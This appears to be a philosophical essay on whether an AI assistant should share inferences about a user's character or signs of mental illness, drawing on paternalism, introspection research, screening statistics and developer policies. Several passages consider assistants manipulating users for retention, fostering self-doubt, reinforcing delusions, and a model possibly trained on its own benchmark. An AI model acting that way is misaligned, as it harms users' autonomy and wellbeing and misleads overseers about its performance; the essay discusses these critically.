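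Bullock mainly challenges defenders of epistemic paternalism to explain why truer beliefs justify interference. If the reason is that they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it would sometimes mean making people's beliefs less accurate. She mentions research suggesting that an inflated self-image can help people avoid depression. An assistant that reasoned this way might protect Ruth's belief that she is easygoing.

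If truth is instead valuable apart from anyone's wellbeing, it is hard to see why it should outweigh personal sovereignty. Bullock imagines playing lectures on quantum mechanics to a sleeping person who has no interest in the subject and will gain nothing but knowledge. Most people would object, though partly because the lectures are secret and the sleeper can't turn them off. An open remark to Ruth needs less justification because she can read it and dismiss it. But the example still suggests that making her beliefs about herself more accurate is not much of a reason by itself to tell her something she would rather not hear.

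### When silence is paternalistic

Dworkin's definition covers omissions as well as actions. He counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference. One of his examples of possible paternalism is a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's limited philosophical ability. The teacher sees something about the student that the student doesn't, and may keep quiet for the student's sake. The student might then spend years on a career that he would have abandoned if he had known.

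It is debatable whether Ruth has a right to an assistant's inferences about her. If she asks about them, her claim is strong, and an assistant that denies having noticed anything to spare her feelings is telling a paternalistic lie. If she hasn't asked, Dworkin's definition doesn't settle the matter, because applying it depends on what the assistant owes her.

Galley's account applies more directly because it makes paternalism depend on the motive for staying silent. In Galley's example, David, a professor who lectures on vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but says nothing because he decides she can't weigh it properly. Galley thinks David treats her paternalistically, as someone to manage rather than reason with. Galley also thinks people have a prima facie duty (one that other considerations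 can outweigh) not to hold back for this reason.

Galley is writing about moral and political beliefs, but an assistant could easily fall into the same pattern. Suppose Ruth snaps at it one evening and it records "User can't handle criticism". For the next year it works around her, praising her drafts and steering her away from awkward subjects. She could have answered an unwelcome remark, but the assistant never tells her what it concluded, so she gets no chance to show that the note is wrong.

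An assistant may also say nothing because its evidence is poor, or because Ruth asked only for a shorter email, and neither reason implies that she is fragile. These silences look the same from outside as paternalistic ones. To tell them apart, a company could give the assistant the same history twice, once with a note that the user is sensitive and once without, and check whether the note alone makes it withhold observations.

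Speaking and staying silent can both express a low opinion of Ruth's judgement, so we can't tell which the assistant should do from the charge of paternalism alone.

### A friend and a company's assistant

Tsai thinks closeness can make paternalism more acceptable. Friends share a history and projects, and they have let each other see their weaknesses, so concern that would be insulting from a stranger may be welcome from them. If the explanation were only that friends know more, a stranger with the same information would have the same permission. Tsai rejects that explanation because he thinks the relationship itself matters.

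An assistant with a year of Ruth's messages is much like that stranger. It knows a great deal about her but hasn't revealed itself to her in the same way. Tsai observes that receiving help can put someone in a slightly inferior position, which matters less when each person depends on the other. If a friend tells Ruth she has been short with people lately, she can reply that he has been too, but she has no equivalent reply to an assistant.

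Bengtson and Midtgaard deny that paternalism is less wrong between intimates, and they reject arguments for that view based on vulnerability, shared projects and better knowledge. If they are right, a friend needs as good a justification for paternalism as anyone else does. On either view, a long history of chats gives an assistant no extra freedom to interfere.

It also matters how many people a remark addresses. Tsai remarks that an official who says Americans need to save more money is less insulting than an in-law who says it to you. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) makes the related argument that general laws are less likely to stigmatise anyone because they don't single people out. An assistant doesn't have this advantage because, although the company sets one policy for millions of users, each user receives a judgement about herself, based on her own messages.

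The policy also spreads one standard of good manners. Ruth's blunt friends and her gentle friends would disagree about her emails, and she could weigh their opinions. If a company with ten million users told the harshest 5 per cent to soften their tone, it would be urging half a million people towards its own idea of politeness. That idea might be wrong in a trade where everyone writes bluntly.

Repeating an observation can turn it into pressure. Across the year, 24 of Ruth's 112 replies were harsh. If the assistant commented on each of them, she would hear about her tone roughly once a fortnight. The first remark might tell her something new. If she read it and carried on as before, she may have decided that she didn't mind, and the tenth remark could work only by wearing her down. It would also imply that she hadn't considered the matter properly the first time, which is the distrust that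 Tsai describes. Soft paternalism, a view Dworkin takes from Joel Feinberg, would permit the first remark but not persistent repetition. It allows others to inform someone who isn't acting fully voluntarily, or to point out flaws in her reasoning, but they must respect her choice if she then makes it voluntarily.

If a company has its assistant make personal remarks purely to keep Ruth subscribed, the remarks aren't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because they aren't meant for her good. They are worse, since paternalists at least mean well. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that precise targeting can make mass communication misleading even when it consists entirely of rational persuasion, because the sender selects who sees which arguments. True observations could mislead in the same way. A company might find that users come back after hearing that they are more guarded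 than they seem, and cancel after hearing that they ask for help with messages they could easily write alone. If it showed Ruth only the first kind of observation, she would get a picture of herself chosen to suit the company, even if everything she read was accurate.

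## Who has the final say about what a person is like?

Suppose Ruth reads that 18 of her 22 replies to people who contradicted her were harsh, and answers, "Maybe, but I respect my colleagues and I want to get on with them." The assistant can show her the messages. Whether it can also dispute what she says about her attitudes and wishes depends on how far we accept first-person authority, the special weight people normally give to what someone says about her own mind. If a man says he has a headache or intends to leave at six, we usually take his word without asking for evidence.

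### Finding out and making up one's mind

One explanation for this authority is that people see their own minds better than anyone else can. The philosopher Richard Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, which summarises his 2001 book, argues that this explanation is incomplete. He distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about themselves. A theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", is about an existing state of mind, and a person answers it by discovering what that state is. A deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", has no answer until the person decides.

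The same words can express either kind. If Ruth asks herself whether she wants to stay in her job, she could look back over the year and count how often she has complained about it. Or she could weigh the pay, the work and the people, and decide. An assistant with her messages could count the complaints better than she can. It could also help her weigh the reasons, but it can't decide for her, because her answer is a commitment that she then has to stand by.

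Moran thinks something similar is true of beliefs. When someone asks Ruth whether she thinks a project will finish on time, she normally answers by thinking about the project, not about herself. He calls this transparency, and an answer reached this way an avowal. Transparency explains why she needs no evidence about herself to say what she believes, and why she also vouches for the belief when she says it.

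On this account, Ruth has no special authority over whether her replies were harsh, but she has more authority over whether she respects her colleagues. Her emails are evidence about that too. Still, if she thinks it over and concludes that her colleagues deserve respect, that conclusion is part of her current attitude. The assistant may reasonably doubt that she will live up to it, but should not treat it as just one more piece of evidence, to be outweighed by 18 messages.

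This authority has limits, which Moran shows with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can evade responsibility by declaring a fresh start and ignoring his many broken resolutions. He can also evade it by studying that record, predicting that he will gamble again and treating the prediction as if it settled what he will do. Ruth could make either mistake. An assistant makes the second easier, because "It says I'm harsh, so that's how I am" sounds like honest self-knowledge and lets her carry on as before.

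Moran's account fits beliefs and intentions better than it fits feelings. A man who is afraid of flying can conclude that aeroplanes are safe and still be afraid. Ruth can likewise decide that a colleague's question was fair and still feel stung by it. She can't determine what she feels by making up her mind, so any authority she has about her feelings must come from knowing them well.

### How well people know their own minds

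People are often wrong about why they do things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

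Philosophers still argue about what this shows. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) points out that a shopper might have seen the pair on the right as the brightest. She would then be correct that she chose it for its brightness, although her belief about the stockings was false. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision but not part of the process of deciding, so people could miss it and still be good at introspection, or observing their own minds. These are reasonable points about introspection, but Ruth could still be wrong about why her replies are harsh.

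The assistant's explanation may be no better. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe, women read a long job application and judged the applicant. The researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants then said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how such details would affect someone.

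The participants' reports about their judgements of the applicant's intelligence correlated with the real effects at .94, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at .98. The participants' reports were nearly useless for how much they liked her and how sympathetic and flexible she seemed (−.31, .14 and .11), and the outsiders did about equally badly. Each correlation rests on only five details, so the low ones are very imprecise. But the participants' reports and the outsiders' guesses were so alike that Nisbett and Wilson think both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about why people do things. The researchers had no special insight either, since they had looked for situations in which they could foresee an influence that the participants would miss, and most of their predictions were wrong.

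An assistant trained on human writing has learned those theories too. If it tells Ruth that she gets harsh because she is insecure, it may only be repeating what people usually say about harsh colleagues.

More recent evidence is more favorable to self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine features, such as a home's size or a film's plot, and participants then reported how much each feature had influenced their choices. The researchers also used a computer model to estimate each feature's influence from the choices themselves. The reports matched these estimates closely, with an average correlation of .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a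 single feature, which is easy to report, but the others were nearly as accurate. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features.

Morris and colleagues also showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them to work out how that person had decided. Even with this complete record, the observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices.

The study also gives some support to outside analysis, because the researchers treated the computer model's estimates as the truth. They could reasonably do this because they had varied the features to separate their effects. Nobody has done that with Ruth's emails. If most contradictions reach her late in the afternoon, when she is tired, neither she nor the assistant can tell from her drafts whether she is reacting to being contradicted or to the time of day.

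Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more sceptical. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make gross errors even about their current conscious experience, and even when they reflect on it at length in good conditions. His examples include whether every case of joy shares a distinctive feeling, and how much of what we see at any moment is clear. Journal Entries' *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection with Eric Schwitzgebel* (2020) quotes his view that Descartes "had it quite backwards" in thinking the mind better known than the outside world.

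If Schwitzgebel is right, we shouldn't treat "I wasn't angry" as beyond challenge. But these examples concern what an experience is like, and someone who can't say what all joy has in common may still know that she is happy. Doubts about Ruth's introspection also don't make the assistant an authority on her feelings, since most of what it knows about them comes from what she has told it.

The assistant would also be unwise to accuse her of denial. Wilson and Dunn say in *Self-Knowledge* that when people fail to know themselves, it is more often because much of the mind, including parts of personality, is inaccessible to consciousness than because they block out unwelcome thoughts. Ruth may have missed her habit without ever avoiding the thought of it.

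### A right not to know

Ruth might accept that the assistant could be right and still not want to hear it. Medical ethicists have debated such wishes at length, because a genetic test can reveal a disease that nobody can prevent. In *The right not to know* (2004), Roberto Andorno defends a right not to know one's genetic status, which he says international biomedical law tends to recognise. He thinks people can have a legitimate interest in avoiding the serious psychological effects of such knowledge. He adds that people must invoke the right explicitly, and that the need to prevent serious harm to someone else can override it.

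Critics say that a right not to know conflicts with autonomy, since a person who refuses important facts is less able to run her own life. Dryla, in *The right to ignorance and autonomy (in Polish)*, examines a well-known version of this criticism by John Harris and Kirsty Keywood, and replies that autonomy as they understand it can't be the supreme value of medical ethics. Davies and Savulescu point out that defenders of the right also appeal to autonomy, which suggests that the two sides disagree about what autonomy is and why it matters. *Rethinking the Right to Genomic Ignorance* proposes speaking of a preference not to know, partly because the right to know and the supposed right not to know don't carry equal moral weight.

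Some of the case for the right not to know also applies to character, since an unwelcome fact about oneself can be painful to learn and can't be unlearned. But Ruth could change how she writes to colleagues, unlike her genes, and not knowing about the habit denies her that chance. The habit is also less private than a gene. If she sends the harsh drafts, her colleagues have read them, and she may be the only person involved who doesn't know. Her colleagues also have an interest in whether she finds out, although Andorno's exception for serious harm to others would hardly cover a few curt messages.

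An assistant's inference about a user is less reliable than a genetic test, so the user's wish not to hear it deserves at least as much respect as a patient's wish not to hear a test result, even if we call the user's wish a preference and not a right.

It is much harder to see how Ruth could use the right. A doctor can ask a patient before a test whether she wants the result, and the patient knows which disease the test is for. An assistant reads a user's messages anyway and may find anything in them. If it then asks Ruth, "Would you like to know something about how you treat colleagues?", it has already told her most of what it found. She can refuse the details, but she will wonder what they are and may imagine something worse.

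The company could ask all users when they sign up, before the assistant has noticed anything about them, whether they want to hear criticism. If it asked only the users the assistant had criticisms of, they could infer from being asked that it had one. But users who choose at sign-up don't know what they are refusing. Someone who says no because she dreads remarks about her marriage might have been glad to hear about her emails, so the company would need to ask about each subject separately.

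If people must invoke the right not to know, it does little for the many users who will never express a preference. Davies and Savulescu note that some ethicists base the right on privacy instead. That would protect a person who has never thought about the subject, because intruding on someone's privacy can be wrong even if she never asked to be left alone. But it would also treat much ordinary conversation as an intrusion, since friends tell each other unwelcome things without asking first. When a remark is about a user's work emails, her silence seems a weak reason to assume she doesn't want to hear it.

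### Can a belief about someone wrong her?

So far the complaint has been about telling Ruth something. Some philosophers think a belief about her could wrong her even if nobody mentioned it. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, compare this to the hurt we feel when people we love believe the worst about us. In one of their examples, a person who has struggled with alcohol stays sober at a party but comes home smelling of wine that another guest spilled, and their spouse concludes that they have started drinking again. The spouse has some evidence and may say nothing, but many people would feel the spouse owes an apology.

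In another case, from Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, a guest at a conference dinner mistakes a returning diner for a waiter and asks where his water is. Basu suggests that we owe it to one another to think of people as people, and not to reduce them to objects in our beliefs.

A natural objection is that a true and well-supported belief can't wrong anyone. In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) think that beliefs can wrong people but explain why this is puzzling. The hurt a belief would cause Ruth has no bearing on whether it is true, so it looks like the wrong kind of reason to give the belief up. If the belief is badly supported, the ordinary standards of evidence already count against it, and morality seems to have nothing to add. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea that beliefs can wrong people, but grants that there is something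 personal in these cases. The suspicious partner arguably owes someone an apology, which a person who commits a logical fallacy typically doesn't.

In *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, Basu (2018) discusses what she calls the supposedly rational racist and argues that an unjust world can supply evidence for morally objectionable beliefs. If an employer has hired only black waiters, for instance, someone may have good evidence that a black man in the room is a waiter, but the man can still reasonably resent the assumption.

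The reply about truth is convincing for the count of Ruth's emails. The count describes what she did, she can check it, and it's hard to say what else anyone who had read the messages should believe. Basu's concern is stronger when an assistant fills gaps with stereotypes, as all the models in *The Personalization Mirage* sometimes did. If an assistant concludes that Ruth resents her manager because office workers often do, she can fairly complain even if the guess is right, because the assistant has judged her by other people's behaviour.

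This applies to an AI assistant whether or not software has beliefs, because the assistant saves notes about a user and acts on them. The note "User was harsh in 18 of 22 replies" records what she did. If the assistant instead writes "User is a harsh person", it treats her future conduct as settled, although she may decide tomorrow to write differently.

### Losing trust in one's own judgement

Ruth can disagree with a single remark, but frequent corrections can make her doubt that her disagreement is worth anything, even if each correction is polite and most are right.

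Suppose Ruth judges the tone of 100 of her drafts and gets 85 right. The assistant disagrees with her about 20 of them. It is right about 12 of those and wrong about 8, so it gets 89 right overall, slightly more than she does. But it comments only when it disagrees, so Ruth hears 20 corrections and no confirmations. If she believes them all, she may conclude that she can't judge tone. If the assistant had also told her each time it agreed, she would have heard 80 confirmations as well.

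Correcting her explanations could do further harm. Bortolotti argues that people's accounts of their own choices, even badly grounded ones, help them see themselves as competent and coherent, and she cites evidence that people who see themselves that way pursue their goals more effectively. If the assistant keeps replying "You weren't busy, you were annoyed", it weakens the user's sense of being competent and coherent. Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that the assistant's explanation could be as badly grounded as the user's.

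Moran's distinction suggests another harm. If Ruth gets used to asking the assistant what she feels or wants, she may start treating her feelings and wants as facts to look up. She could accept on good evidence that she resents Tom without ever considering whether he has done anything to deserve it. Moran calls this purely external way of knowing one's attitudes alienated.

People sometimes call such treatment gaslighting, after the 1944 film *Gaslight*, in which a husband tries to drive his wife mad. In *On Gaslighting* (2024), the philosopher Kate Abramson defines the word more narrowly. According to Publishers Weekly, she says that gaslighting occurs when one person makes another feel that her reactions are crazy and "that she isn't capable of forming apt beliefs." In Michigan Public's *Are you sure you know what 'gaslighting' is?* (2026), Abramson says that an ordinary liar wants someone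 to believe a particular thing, whereas a gaslighter undermines that person's ability to deliberate at all.

A sincere but mistaken assistant doesn't fit this account. When it tells Ruth that a draft is harsh, it is trying to inform her about the draft, and her loss of confidence is a side effect. Manne (2023) notes that several definitions of gaslighting, including an earlier one by Abramson, likewise focus on how gaslighters try to portray their victims as crazy or make them feel crazy. Calling Ruth's draft harsh is much milder than calling her crazy.

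The assistant's lack of a plan doesn't fully rule out gaslighting, though, because Abramson says real gaslighters, unlike the husband in the film, often aren't consciously trying to drive anyone mad. If a company found that users who doubted themselves came back more often, and trained its assistant to encourage that doubt, the term would fit better. Abramson also rejects the idea of "structural gaslighting", in which social structures cause the harm, so she would presumably look for the people responsible.

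The result for Ruth may be much the same either way. She might start checking every message before she sends it, or accept that she was rude when she was only direct. A gaslighter's victim may recover some confidence once she discovers what he was doing, but Ruth would find only that the assistant had meant well and had often been right, which gives her less reason to trust herself again.

### How outside observation can serve autonomy

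Ruth's authority over her own life is also a reason to tell her. People make choices based partly on what they believe about themselves. Suppose she wants her junior colleagues to feel free to correct her. If she thinks she takes correction well, she will see nothing to change, and each harsh reply will work against a goal she chose without the assistant's influence.

Until she learned about the 18 replies, she didn't know there was anything to decide. Now she can wait an hour before answering, ask a friend to read the difficult messages, or decide that being corrected matters less to her than she thought.

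Moran's account supports this argument, since ignoring one's record is one of the gambler's two evasions. A gambler who believes he can stop after one bet will walk into the casino, while one who knows he has never stopped after one can leave his bank card with his sister. The second man sees his weakness more accurately and has more control over what he does.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that if people knew a garment's position affected their judgement of it, they would try to correct for it. They did not test this, and Ruth may find that knowing about a habit doesn't stop it. But she can't deliberately correct a habit she doesn't know she has. She might also learn to notice her irritation as she types, although *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains why it is hard to show that training improves people's access to their own minds and not just their guesses about them.

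A defender of the right not to know can answer that people also exercise autonomy when they choose what to hear. That is a good reason to respect a refusal, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet with someone who has never refused, because the assistant would then be making the choice for her.

The argument depends on the observation being accurate. If Ruth is no harsher than anyone else in her office and the assistant persuades her that she is, she may start apologising for ordinary emails and drop objections she was right to raise.

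## What if the assistant notices signs of illness?

Suppose Ruth starts writing to the assistant at four in the morning, says she feels better than ever on three hours' sleep, and asks for help with a resignation letter so that she can start two companies. She may be excited about a good idea, or she may be entering mania, a state of abnormally high energy in which people sleep little and often make reckless decisions. If so, the illness itself may stop her from seeing that anything is wrong, and she could lose her job and savings if the assistant says nothing.

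Psychiatrists use the word "insight" for a person's awareness that they are ill. According to *Insight into schizophrenia*, a lack of insight was the most common symptom of schizophrenia in two influential international studies. Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, studied 52 inpatients with mania and found better insight in those who were older or had been ill for longer. Perhaps people learn to recognise their own episodes, in which case insight would be poorest in a first episode, when neither the person nor their family has reason to expect one.

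This weakens the usual reasons for deferring to the user. For example, respecting her wish not to know something assumes that she can weigh what she is refusing.

### What relatives notice

Relatives often notice psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) before the person who has it does. In *Pathways to Care*, a study in Karachi, the family noticed the first change in 41 per cent of cases and the patient in 11 per cent. *Service user and carer experiences of seeking help*, an interview study in Britain, also found that family members often recognised the illness first. But both studies looked back at people who turned out to be ill, so they can't show how often families worry about someone who is well.

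Dementia researchers have measured both kinds of error. *Diagnostic accuracy of Ascertain Dementia 8-item Questionnaire by participant and informant* (Tanwani, Danquah and colleagues, 2023) combines studies of the AD8, a set of eight yes-or-no questions about problems such as repeating stories or forgetting the month. Either the older person or an informant can answer, and two or more yeses count as a warning. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

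| Condition | Who answered | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cognitive impairment | Informant | 80% | 79% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | Patient | 57% | 71% |
| Dementia | Informant | 91% | 64% |
| Dementia | Patient | 82% | 75% |

Informants were clearly better than patients at spotting mild cognitive impairment, a decline that doesn't yet disrupt daily life. For dementia, they caught more cases but also raised more false alarms. On a measure that combines both errors, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, informants and patients scored about the same for dementia (.80 and .79). The result for mild impairment may overstate informants' accuracy. Many of the studies based the diagnosis on a scale that relies on what an informant says, so a relative's opinion could be part of both the test and the diagnosis used to check it.

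*Informant accuracy of IQCODE, AD8 and GPCOGi for diagnosis of dementia* (Chingono, Creavin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same questions on informants of 238 patients in south-west England, all over 70 and with some concern about their memory or thinking. The informants' answers flagged 97 per cent of the patients with dementia and 68 per cent of those without it. Many of the patients without dementia had milder problems, but the answers also flagged 28 of the 47 whose cognition was normal. The paper concludes that an informant can help rule out dementia but not confirm it.

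Patients also notice some signs themselves. In *Examining the role of participant and study partner report*, people who reported many memory complaints developed dementia at twice the rate of others, and people whose informants reported many complaints did so at 2.5 times the rate. Krejčí, Matušková and colleagues found in *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults* that informants' ratings matched patients' memory problems more closely, but that patients' own reports of apathy were associated with poor attention, which informants may miss.

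A disagreement between someone and her friends about her traits ordinarily shows only that at least one side is mistaken, but in dementia it may also be a symptom. *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment* describes three studies in which patients were more likely to develop dementia later if their accounts differed more from an informant's, although not every study in the review found that awareness mattered.

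Personality disorders are harder to judge because no brain scan or memory test can settle the diagnosis. Borderline personality disorder, for example, involves unstable moods, relationships and sense of self. Morey (2014), in *Borderline features are associated with inaccurate trait self-estimations*, describes a study by Zimmerman and colleagues in which interviews with patients led to that diagnosis in 9.1 per cent of cases, and interviews with informants in 27.3 per cent. These figures don't show whether the patients lacked insight or relatives worn down by years of quarrels described them too harshly. Morey adds that informants often agree with each other little better than they agree with the patient, and that for some features the patient's own report is the better predictor.

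Morey's own study suggests how someone can know the facts that make up a trait and still miss the trait. He asked 104 students to place themselves on the Big Five and then gave them a 60-item questionnaire. The ten with the most borderline features thought they were slightly above average in agreeableness and conscientiousness, but their questionnaire answers placed them 1.3 and 1.6 standard deviations below average. The group is tiny, and people who admit to faults on one questionnaire tend to admit to them on the next. Still, these students could evidently report details that contradicted their general view of themselves.

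### Detecting illness from what people write

In the study of brief diaries mentioned earlier, models' ratings of psychiatric symptoms agreed with patients' own reports about as well as other people's ratings did. But agreement with self-reports means little in mania, since someone may report feeling wonderful during an episode. Diaries kept for researchers also contain far more information about a person's state than a request for a recipe does.

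OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the main figures for ordinary use. The company estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that the share of users amounted to about 560,000 people a week.

Those people have not been diagnosed with anything. Some may have been writing fiction or joking, and other users who were seriously ill may have asked only about unrelated topics. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such figures. It also says that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false positives, as in testing for a rare disease.

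### A screening calculation

Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 users have a condition, and a detector has 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity.

| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged users, about 14 per cent, have the condition. Healthy users outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the healthy users produces far more flags than correctly flagging 80 per cent of the ill ones.

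This is why a test looks so much better in selected samples than it would in ordinary use. In the studies of mild cognitive impairment that Tanwani and colleagues combined, 42 per cent of the people had the condition, and 73 per cent of the informants' warnings were correct. If only 10 per cent had it and the questions were just as accurate, about 30 per cent of the warnings would be correct.

For psychosis and mania, an even larger share of warnings would be wrong. If OpenAI's 0.07 per cent were the true rate, 70 users in 100,000 would be affected in a given week. The detector in the table would find 56 of them and wrongly flag nearly 5,000 others, so about 1 per cent of its warnings would be right. For half of its warnings to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one healthy user in 1,800.

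OpenAI's system may be roughly that good. If 0.07 per cent is the share of users it flags, it wrongly flags at most about 7 in 10,000. But most of those flagged could still be well, and OpenAI doesn't say how many are.

Warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are wrong. In the 1 per cent case there are about six false warnings for each correct one, so warning people is worthwhile if a correct warning does more than six times as much good as a false one does harm. A suggestion to see a doctor before resigning could easily meet that condition when the alternative is untreated mania. At 0.07 per cent there are nearly 90 false warnings for each correct one, so a correct warning would have to do nearly 90 times as much good as a false one does harm.

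A second test helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose all 5,750 flagged users see a doctor whose examination is only as accurate as the detector but whose errors are independent of it. The doctor would diagnose the condition in 640 of the users who have it and about 250 of those who don't, so 72 per cent of the people flagged twice would have the condition. Having the same model reread the same messages would help much less, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

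### What developers tell their assistants to do

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models from encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania. The rule has "root" authority, so neither users nor companies building on the model can switch it off. The model should acknowledge what the user feels without endorsing unfounded beliefs that could lead to distress.

The examples show how the reply should change with the signs of illness. If a user remarks that newscasters can read his thoughts, the model may ask whether there were times when they said nothing related to what he was thinking. If he adds that this is starting to stress him, the model should suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts. Another user, after two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI's preferred reply mentions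 the lack of sleep, says the decision may be impulsive, and recommends talking to a mental-health professional or a loved one, without listing any flights.

That last reply is close to what Ruth would need, but it would be a mistake if the user were healthy. A student who has stayed up for two nights to finish a thesis and talks grandly about it would get a referral when they had asked for a flight.

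Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the prompt of 1 September, tells Claude not to name a diagnosis that the user hasn't disclosed, even conversationally. Claude may describe what the person is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the 9 November prompt for another model, also rules out diagnosis. Both prompts tell Claude to share its concerns openly if it sees signs of mania or psychosis that the person seems unaware of. They add that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not detachment from reality.

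Under the September prompt, Claude should avoid claims about anyone's mental state, but it can hardly voice a concern about possible mania without implying one. Presumably it can resolve this by mentioning the sleep and the resignation letter and leaving the explanation open.

Both prompts also tell Claude not to recount or audit the conversation when it raises a mental-health concern. By contrast, a count of Ruth's messages would help her check a remark about her temper. Anthropic gives no reason for the instruction, but a plausible one is that a frightened person who receives a list of her own strange statements may feel watched or start defending each one. Without those details, though, a user who is well has a harder time disputing the concern.

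Memory settings limit what an assistant can notice. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since 25 August topics such as health have stayed out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in. This protects people from a stored note that they seem unstable. It also makes a slow decline harder to see, because someone's confusion in October suggests a decline only if she wrote more clearly in March.

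### When assistants miss the signs or make things worse

OpenAI has admitted that its model GPT-4o had in some instances "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Delusional Thinking*. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) summarises documented cases in which users' delusions came to include beliefs about the AI itself. Some of these people had earlier psychotic or mood disorders, used stimulants, were isolated or were sleeping badly. Others had no psychiatric history, so a company can't protect users just by asking about past illness.

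These cases also complicate the advice to speak up. Someone who believes the assistant is a conscious being with a secret mission for him may take its suggestion to see a doctor as a test of his loyalty, or as proof that its makers have silenced it, but he would not interpret a warning from his sister in these ways.

OpenAI's post of October 2025 reports that the updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules 92 per cent of the time in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27 per cent for the previous version. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* finds this jump suspicious and suggests that OpenAI may in effect have trained the model on the test. The other results give some support to that suspicion. Failures fell by 89 per cent on the automated test but by an estimated 65 per cent in real traffic, and clinicians who compared responses to hard cases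 found 39 per cent fewer bad responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o. These comparisons use different conversations and partly different models, so the figures needn't match, but they all point to an improvement.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests around cases its models were handling badly, so 92 per cent is not the success rate in everyday use. It is also not entirely clear which responses are desirable, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

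Outside testers have had mixed results. In late 2025, eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* described research in which a psychiatrist and a psychologist played patients with various conditions. ChatGPT-5 missed clear warning signs and failed to challenge irrational beliefs. When a tester for Common Sense Media described symptoms of serious psychosis to Claude and refused help, Claude stayed on the subject and named the situation directly. The organisation still advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental-health support. A handful of role-plays can show that a failure is possible, but measuring how often it happens would take more evidence.

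How well an assistant responds may also depend on the app. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on its own site. Other companies that build apps on these models write their own prompts, which may not include the fix.

### Users wrongly treated as unwell

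None of these results measure how many healthy users an assistant treated as ill. Tests that include only people in trouble can't detect that error, just as tests of sycophancy can miss needless criticism. The closest result is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. That doesn't measure this error, because an assistant can answer a request in full and still tell a healthy user that they sound manic.

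Such mistakes have consequences beyond insulting the user. OpenAI says it now reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models, so a false alarm may change which model answers. A user who wanted to talk about a bereavement or an unusual religious experience may also learn to keep such things to herself.

The worst thing about a false accusation of illness is that denying it can seem to confirm it. If people with mania often lack insight, a manic person would say "I'm fine", but so would nearly every healthy person. Suppose that among the 5,750 flagged users, 70 per cent of the ill and 95 per cent of the healthy deny that anything is wrong. Then 560 ill people and about 4,700 healthy people deny it, so a user who denies being ill has an 11 per cent chance of being ill, compared with 14 per cent for all flagged users. A denial should therefore reassure the assistant, but only slightly. It should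 make the assistant more suspicious only if ill people deny illness more often than healthy people do.

### Incidental findings

Doctors have long faced a similar problem. A radiologist who checks a chest scan for a broken rib may notice a small spot on the lung. Doctors call this an incidental finding, a result unrelated to the reason for the test. Most such spots are harmless, but a few are early cancers. The radiologist normally records the spot's size and position, even though nobody asked about it. She doesn't diagnose lung cancer from one image, but recommends another scan if the spot's size, its position or the patient's history warrants one.

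Doctors give most weight to findings that are serious and that someone can act on. By that standard, the case for telling Ruth is strong, since mania is dangerous and treatable. The case is weaker for an older user who has asked the same question three times this week, because there may be little treatment for mild cognitive impairment. But confusion sometimes comes from a medicine or an infection that a doctor could deal with.

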